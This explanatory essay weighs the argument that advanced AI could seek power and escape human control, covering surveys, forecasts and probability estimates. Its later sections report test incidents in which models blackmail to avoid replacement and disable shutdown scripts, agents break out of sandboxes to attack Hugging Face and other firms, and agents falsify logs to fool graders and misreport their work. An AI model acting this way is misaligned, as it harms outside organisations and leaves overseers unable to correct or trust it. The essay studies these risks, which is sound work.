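**The systems pursue goals.** A company will pay more for an agent that can plan and finish a month's work than for one that needs instructions every few minutes.

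**The goals differ from what people intended.** Developers train a language model with rewards rather than writing a goal into it, and those rewards can encourage behaviour the developers didn't want, such as flattery. If a bank rewards an agent for reducing recorded complaints, the agent may learn to make complaining difficult.

**Power helps with almost any goal.** The bank's agent can keep complaints down more reliably if it has more computing power and access to more of the bank's systems. Instrumental convergence therefore means an agent has a reason to gain resources as well as to avoid being switched off.

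**People fail to correct the problem.** A capable agent may behave well during tests because misbehaving would lead its makers to retrain it. Competition may also push companies to release systems they don't fully trust. Carlsmith points out that, unlike a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but passive, an agent that resists correction would work against the people trying to fix the problem.

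People might die because AI systems took resources that people need, or because the systems removed anyone able to interfere. The systems wouldn't have to hate anyone, so this fear doesn't depend on attributing mental states to them. People could also lose control without any system seeking power, through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A toy calculation shows why so many goals might favour staying on. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. Of all the ways its goal could rank these ten outcomes, 90% put one of the nine first and so give the agent a reason to stay on. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for a range of simple environments in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

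The proof concerns perfectly rational agents with randomly chosen goals. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can reward a system for accepting shutdown. One of the main disputes is whether such training would still work on a system much more capable than its trainers.

### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that the two go together in humans because both evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, and that an engineer can build intelligence without the desire for power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but largely solitary and show little interest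 in dominating each other.

This is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence automatically produces ambition, but instrumental convergence doesn't assume a drive to dominate or a fear of death. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example, a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answers that engineers would build in constraints and fix such faults as they appeared. The disagreement then has little to do with evolution and is about whether engineers can control a very capable system.

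A different objection is that current systems may not have stable goals. A language model can pursue one outcome under one set of instructions and the opposite under another. An agent whose aims disappear at the end of each task has little reason to spend years gaining power. Carlsmith also acknowledges that companies might do most of the work with collections of specialised programs, none of which plans in the sense the argument requires.

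That is reassuring about today's models, but developers are trying to build agents that stick to a task for longer, and persistence helps make an agent useful. An agent can also do serious damage during a single task, though a permanent takeover would probably require either lasting goals or many copies of a system working towards the same end.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith put a probability on his version of the argument by estimating how likely each premise was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplying the results.

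| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
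| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these, but differences of that size change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%.

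Chained estimates can also come out too low if people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, since ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. People also struggle to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises came true. Someone who had seen AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage might be far more pessimistic about what came next. And a catastrophe could happen in a way the premises leave out, so Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound.

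Other biases push the estimate up. A detailed story can make an unlikely future easy to picture, and Carlsmith has a "background sense" that visions of this kind are generally wrong. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with do so because it worries them. Guessing the final probability directly, instead of multiplying the probabilities of each step, wouldn't help, because that hides how many things have to go wrong.

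The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree. AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises more plausible, but someone who is certain of both and accepts Carlsmith's other figures gets a total of about 10%. To get a much higher total, they have to be more pessimistic than he was in 2021 about whether people can build safe systems or correct unsafe ones.

### Near-certain doom and normal technology

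Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that using current methods to build AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. MIRI campaigns against building such AI. Their colleague Aaron Scher says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build it and "we don't know how to do that safely".

They argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what goals result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, yet people also enjoy artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the same taste but provide little or no energy. An AI system's goals might be just as far from what its makers rewarded. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports their further claim that trained goals may stop mattering once a system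 can rewrite itself. A failed attempt to control such a system could be fatal, so people might not get a second try.

The comparison with evolution supports the worry that training can go wrong, but it is weaker support for the claim that extinction is almost certain. Unlike evolution, developers can plan ahead and inspect what they make, so they can test a model, discard it and train another. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that tests on weaker systems may not reveal how a much more capable one will behave. They may be right, but extinction is almost certain only if every promising way of detecting or correcting the problem fails.

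In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations take time to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes can kill. They argue that a system's power depends on the access people give it as well as on its intelligence, and that a business agent that pursued its instructions in absurd or harmful ways would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They recommend limiting what systems can do and monitoring them, which works even if nobody can be sure of a system's goals.

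Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits hospitals and power stations better than it fits AI companies, which use their newest models before anyone else does. The agents that broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026 were still being tested, so cautious customers had no chance to reject them. But those incidents don't show that the agents could have resisted a determined effort to stop them. The methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend have a good chance of working if companies have years between the first serious failures and the arrival of systems that can evade control, but they may come too late if companies have only months.

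### What AI researchers say

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better by |
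|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 and 2022 figures come from a question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, which gave extinction as an example, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The later figures come from a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. TVW quotes Scher describing the latest median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people lose power and survive.

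The average answer in the latest survey was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. They answered in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect later events.

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions got similar answers. This is evidence that the results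 don't depend on the wording of one question, but it doesn't show what the researchers who didn't reply think.

A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the survey as evidence that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about false information, which is far more likely.

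Researchers' answers about timing are a stronger reason for caution. In the 2024 survey, they expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2042, but didn't expect it to be possible to fully automate every occupation until 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but probably not enough to explain a 56-year gap. People who give such different answers to similar questions probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

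*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from less than 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), but they don't all refer to the same outcome. Its 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano matches his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%.

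Even identical percentages can mean different things:

| Source | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (International Business Times) | AI kills all humans | a decade | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey (Portfolio) | extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | no deadline | 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative (NDTV) | more than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

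In the MIT study, a cyberattack could count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said of his own estimate that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a tournament in 2022 to get better estimates. For months, 169 people debated and revised their forecasts. Some were experts on AI or other threats, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within a year or so.

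The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

The two groups probably start from different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters look for similar cases in history, which contains many failed predictions of doom and no human extinction. Experts put more weight on how AI might differ from earlier technology. They know more about AI, but many entered the field because they were already worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of such selection. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a question similar to the one in the 2023 AI Impacts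 survey, ten times the researchers' median.

In a follow-up study published in 2024, the institute had 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics discuss AI for eight weeks. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%, so they were almost as far apart as when they began. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, and both groups thought AI had a substantial chance of causing very bad outcomes in that period. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such outcomes and how quickly society would react.

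Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. We can check a forecaster who often says "10%" by collecting a hundred such forecasts and seeing whether about ten of the events happened. But if humanity is still here in 2100, its survival will be consistent with an extinction forecast of 0.38%, 3% or even 50%.

Shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and both groups have made large mistakes in them, underestimating AI at mathematics and overestimating how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Experts and superforecasters also predicted that 27% of the AI group in the biology trial would finish the central tasks, about five times the actual share, Hong and colleagues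 report. When the institute checked the tournament's early questions, it found no clear link between how well people had forecast them and how worried they were about extinction.

The forecasts can still inform decisions. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to an average of 30 million deaths, which would justify spending a great deal on prevention if the estimate is roughly right. But the forecasts can't show whether the risk is closer to 0.4% or 10%, which matters when the proposed remedy would mean giving up years of medical and economic progress.

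### Calls for a slowdown and the companies' interests

In September 2026, people who build AI systems began making these warnings more publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". A safety researcher still at Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

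Their employers partly agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing development, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, published a call for a slower pace and independent evaluation of models, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. In 2023, Altman and other industry leaders had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called reducing that risk "a global priority", and then continued to build more powerful systems.

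Critics suspect that such warnings serve the companies. Calling a product dangerous also advertises its power. According to TVW, some sceptics worry that strict rules could favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and audits, over smaller competitors. In the same source, LeCun says that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to supply most of people's information. An agreed slowdown could also protect whichever companies were ahead when it began.

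These are good reasons to check who would benefit from a particular rule, but weaker reasons to dismiss the warnings. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and people who resign have less to gain from their former employer's sales. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yudkowsky was making similar arguments long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta for years and now runs a company developing an alternative to large language models. A company may sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it, so the warning has to be judged on the arguments for it.

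AI researchers disagree about whether a slowdown is needed. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said faster progress and 29% said the existing pace. In October 2026, nearly 40% of 103 researchers favoured slowing the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That sample was small and its question differed from AI Impacts', so comparing the two results doesn't show whether support grew.

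Most of the national security specialists surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

Since companies and countries fear falling behind, they would probably have to agree to slow down together. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors could count missiles and silos. They can also find a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside whether its computers are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions.

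## What AI systems have done against their instructions

Researchers can already check the early steps of the argument about losing control by testing whether AI agents break rules to finish a task, take access nobody gave them or interfere with attempts to switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will too unless developers do a lot to prevent it, and that some will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. Tests can establish that some models resist now, which makes it more likely that later ones will. But when a model disables a script to finish a few maths problems, that doesn't show what it would do if human lives were at stake.

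### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

The system card for Claude Opus 4, quoted by Willison, describes Anthropic's blackmail test, in which emails implied that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. In 2025 Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reproduces highlights of Anthropic's paper, each model had a harmless business goal and could send emails and read sensitive information. The model then faced either replacement or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal.

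Sluijs (2026) notes in *Agentic Misalignment Threat File* that the highest blackmail rate was 96 in 100 runs. Anthropic reported that rate for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 80% for several other models. In a more extreme scenario, most models took a step that would have led to someone's death.

These rates are weak evidence about normal use because the scenario was contrived, as Summerfield and colleagues objected. Anthropic knew of no such case outside its tests at the time, but it attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes this phrase among its examples of Anthropic's wording. The models' written reasoning did weigh what a threat would achieve, but a model writing the part of a cornered employee would produce the same text.

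Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. The model blackmailed someone in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise that a scenario is fictional. It also makes good test results harder to trust, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than at other times.

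Later models did much better. Anthropic has reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, blackmailed anyone in this test. But it also reported, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the same autumn, that the model often recognised tests and behaved unusually well when it did. Good results on a famous test may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in situations its developer didn't think of.

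Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the shutdown tests that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, in which models worked through maths problems. It counted a model as resisting if the model kept answering problems after a script should have shut it down. In early results, OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. A larger study of 13 models found resistance rates as high as 97%, but the rates depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

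### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The break-ins of summer 2026 also began in tests, but they affected real organisations. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

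About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

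The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

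Within hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain the flags by another route. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to reject any flag found the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. The attack did not raise their scores.

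Much of this account relies on the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused, but of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

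The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained small falsified entries. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader rather than people. This matters for judging intent, but the false entries could also mislead people, who rely on the same records to find out what happened.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp the significance. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and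 disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events the following day.

The independent investigation has serious limits. The investigators had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation also covered events only through 13 July, before the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

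### Anthropic's search and the British tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

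The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had written that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
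- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That is fair for runs in which the model had good reason to think everything was simulated, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after noticing that this wasn't true. Anthropic sees some sign that newer models respond better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this.

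Between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

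AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. Out-Law reports that it had switched off some safeguards, given the agents internet access and had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. Even so, the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated and included "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

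| Incident | Extent | Effect on outsiders | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | about 700 agents | Hugging Face's servers compromised and some private data taken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models, April–July | 6 of 141,006 runs | three organisations breached | Anthropic, in a later search |
| AISI's tests, July | 10 of 122 runs | no known harm | AISI, during the tests |

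AISI's 8% rate and Anthropic's rate of about 1 in 23,500 aren't comparable. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it tried. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would do this in ordinary use.

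### Pauses and a shelved release

Anthropic temporarily halted training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. It also tightened its monitoring. When one of the most severe alerts occurred, staff were now expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

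On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. It isn't clear whether the 30-minute rule applied to this alert. Detection was far faster than in July, but agents working as fast as they did at Hugging Face could do a lot in two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

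A week later OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and exceeded its authorisation without checking back. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Developers can't simply train away this persistence, because customers pay for it.

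AISI had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, the version that OpenAI did release. In simulations, the model attacked outside software suppliers without permission in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some of these runs, its instructions had forbidden attacks on any target not on a list. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

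OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company can find a fault before release and call off the launch because of it. But OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests, so outsiders can't tell how close earlier models came to failing.

### Escape, a better score or a bad test

Many people would say that OpenAI's agents wanted to escape in the July attack. Without the word "wanted", the claim is that agents with a hard task broke into another company's computers. The harm remains, so the fear passes the restatement test, but the restated claim doesn't explain why the agents broke in.

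Some of the agents' actions fit an escape, since they left the environment meant to contain them, gathered passwords and spread through other people's systems. But they mostly used that access to work on the test. The investigators had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in learning about the grader or gaining access to it. The investigators did not check these labels closely. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

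Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Agents trying above all to keep themselves running would have avoided this. The evidence therefore makes a wish to escape a poor explanation of what they did in July. It can't rule out every such wish, since the investigators didn't examine what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

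The pursuit of a score explains more. Developers use the term "reward hacking" for a model earning a reward in a way they didn't intend. OpenAI says that agents looking for solutions online were a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think understanding the grader mattered more than stealing answers. Either would be reward hacking. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the test environment, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

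The score doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Agents with different tasks helped one another to their own detriment, and 21 of the 100 gave helping others or strengthening the group as a reason for joining the attack. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents learned to work in teams.

OpenAI's test was badly configured. The tasks were often impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere, and OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it used in other settings, which gave them the chance. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. Configuration explains even more of what happened at Anthropic, where the models had false information about where they were. But it can't fully explain what happened at OpenAI, because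 the agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, many wrote that Hugging Face was off limits, and a few declined to take part under the same conditions.

These last two explanations are compatible. The faulty test created the opportunity, and training had produced agents that would take it.

### Why chasing a score can be dangerous

An agent that tries every route to a high score will treat a security barrier like any other obstacle. Harm to outsiders doesn't lower the score unless the developer has set a penalty for it. Suppose a company tells an agent to get a delayed shipment through customs by Friday and judges it only on whether the goods arrive. An agent that got the goods through with a forged certificate would be judged successful, and it could do this without any ill will.

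Better scoring helps, but the agents at Hugging Face had partly imagined the score they were working towards, and they spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist. Developers therefore have to consider what an agent will infer about its reward, as well as what the reward is.

The incident also provides evidence that power helps with almost any goal, which is one step in the argument about losing control. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials because these might be useful to the group later, though no one had told them to value access. The investigators classified the reasoning of 100 agents, and 66 showed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

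It also weakens the reassurance that agents whose aims end with their task won't spend years building up power. In July, agents that were running out of time left notes for newer ones, which took over their projects, so the shared effort continued after some of the agents had stopped. The effort lasted days rather than years, and the agents often got in one another's way. Even so, many copies of a model can pursue a shared aim even if no single copy has a lasting one.

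### What would make the danger look larger or smaller

The agents did real damage to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, and the two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the breaches. But people discovered each incident and cut off access or stopped the runs. OpenAI's public account mentions no agent that stayed active after the company shut the tests down.

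Human action was only part of what stopped the July attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, before Hugging Face shut out the others, and the investigators don't know why. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. This suggests that the technology is promising, but OpenAI already had it and failed to use it there. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and their users may not monitor them at all.

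Because these incidents happened with reduced safeguards, they are a poor guide to what a customer's agent will do, but a better one to what the models can do when a safeguard fails or someone removes it.

There would be more reason to worry if agents did similar things in ordinary products with the safeguards on, hid their actions from people rather than from a grader, or kept pursuing an aim after their task had ended. The same is true if training against this behaviour only made it harder to detect. AISI's results for three successive OpenAI models already suggest a worrying trend, although the tests were simulated.

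Concern should fall if tests show that capable agents given an impossible task report the problem and stop, even though they can't tell they are being tested. OpenAI says it now rewards models for this behaviour. Anthropic's research model did something similar when it abandoned its attack, but only after it had broken in.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, The Decoder reports. The logs would be most useful if companies also published how many runs they had checked and under what conditions. Otherwise, a rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more of them, or that companies are checking more closely.
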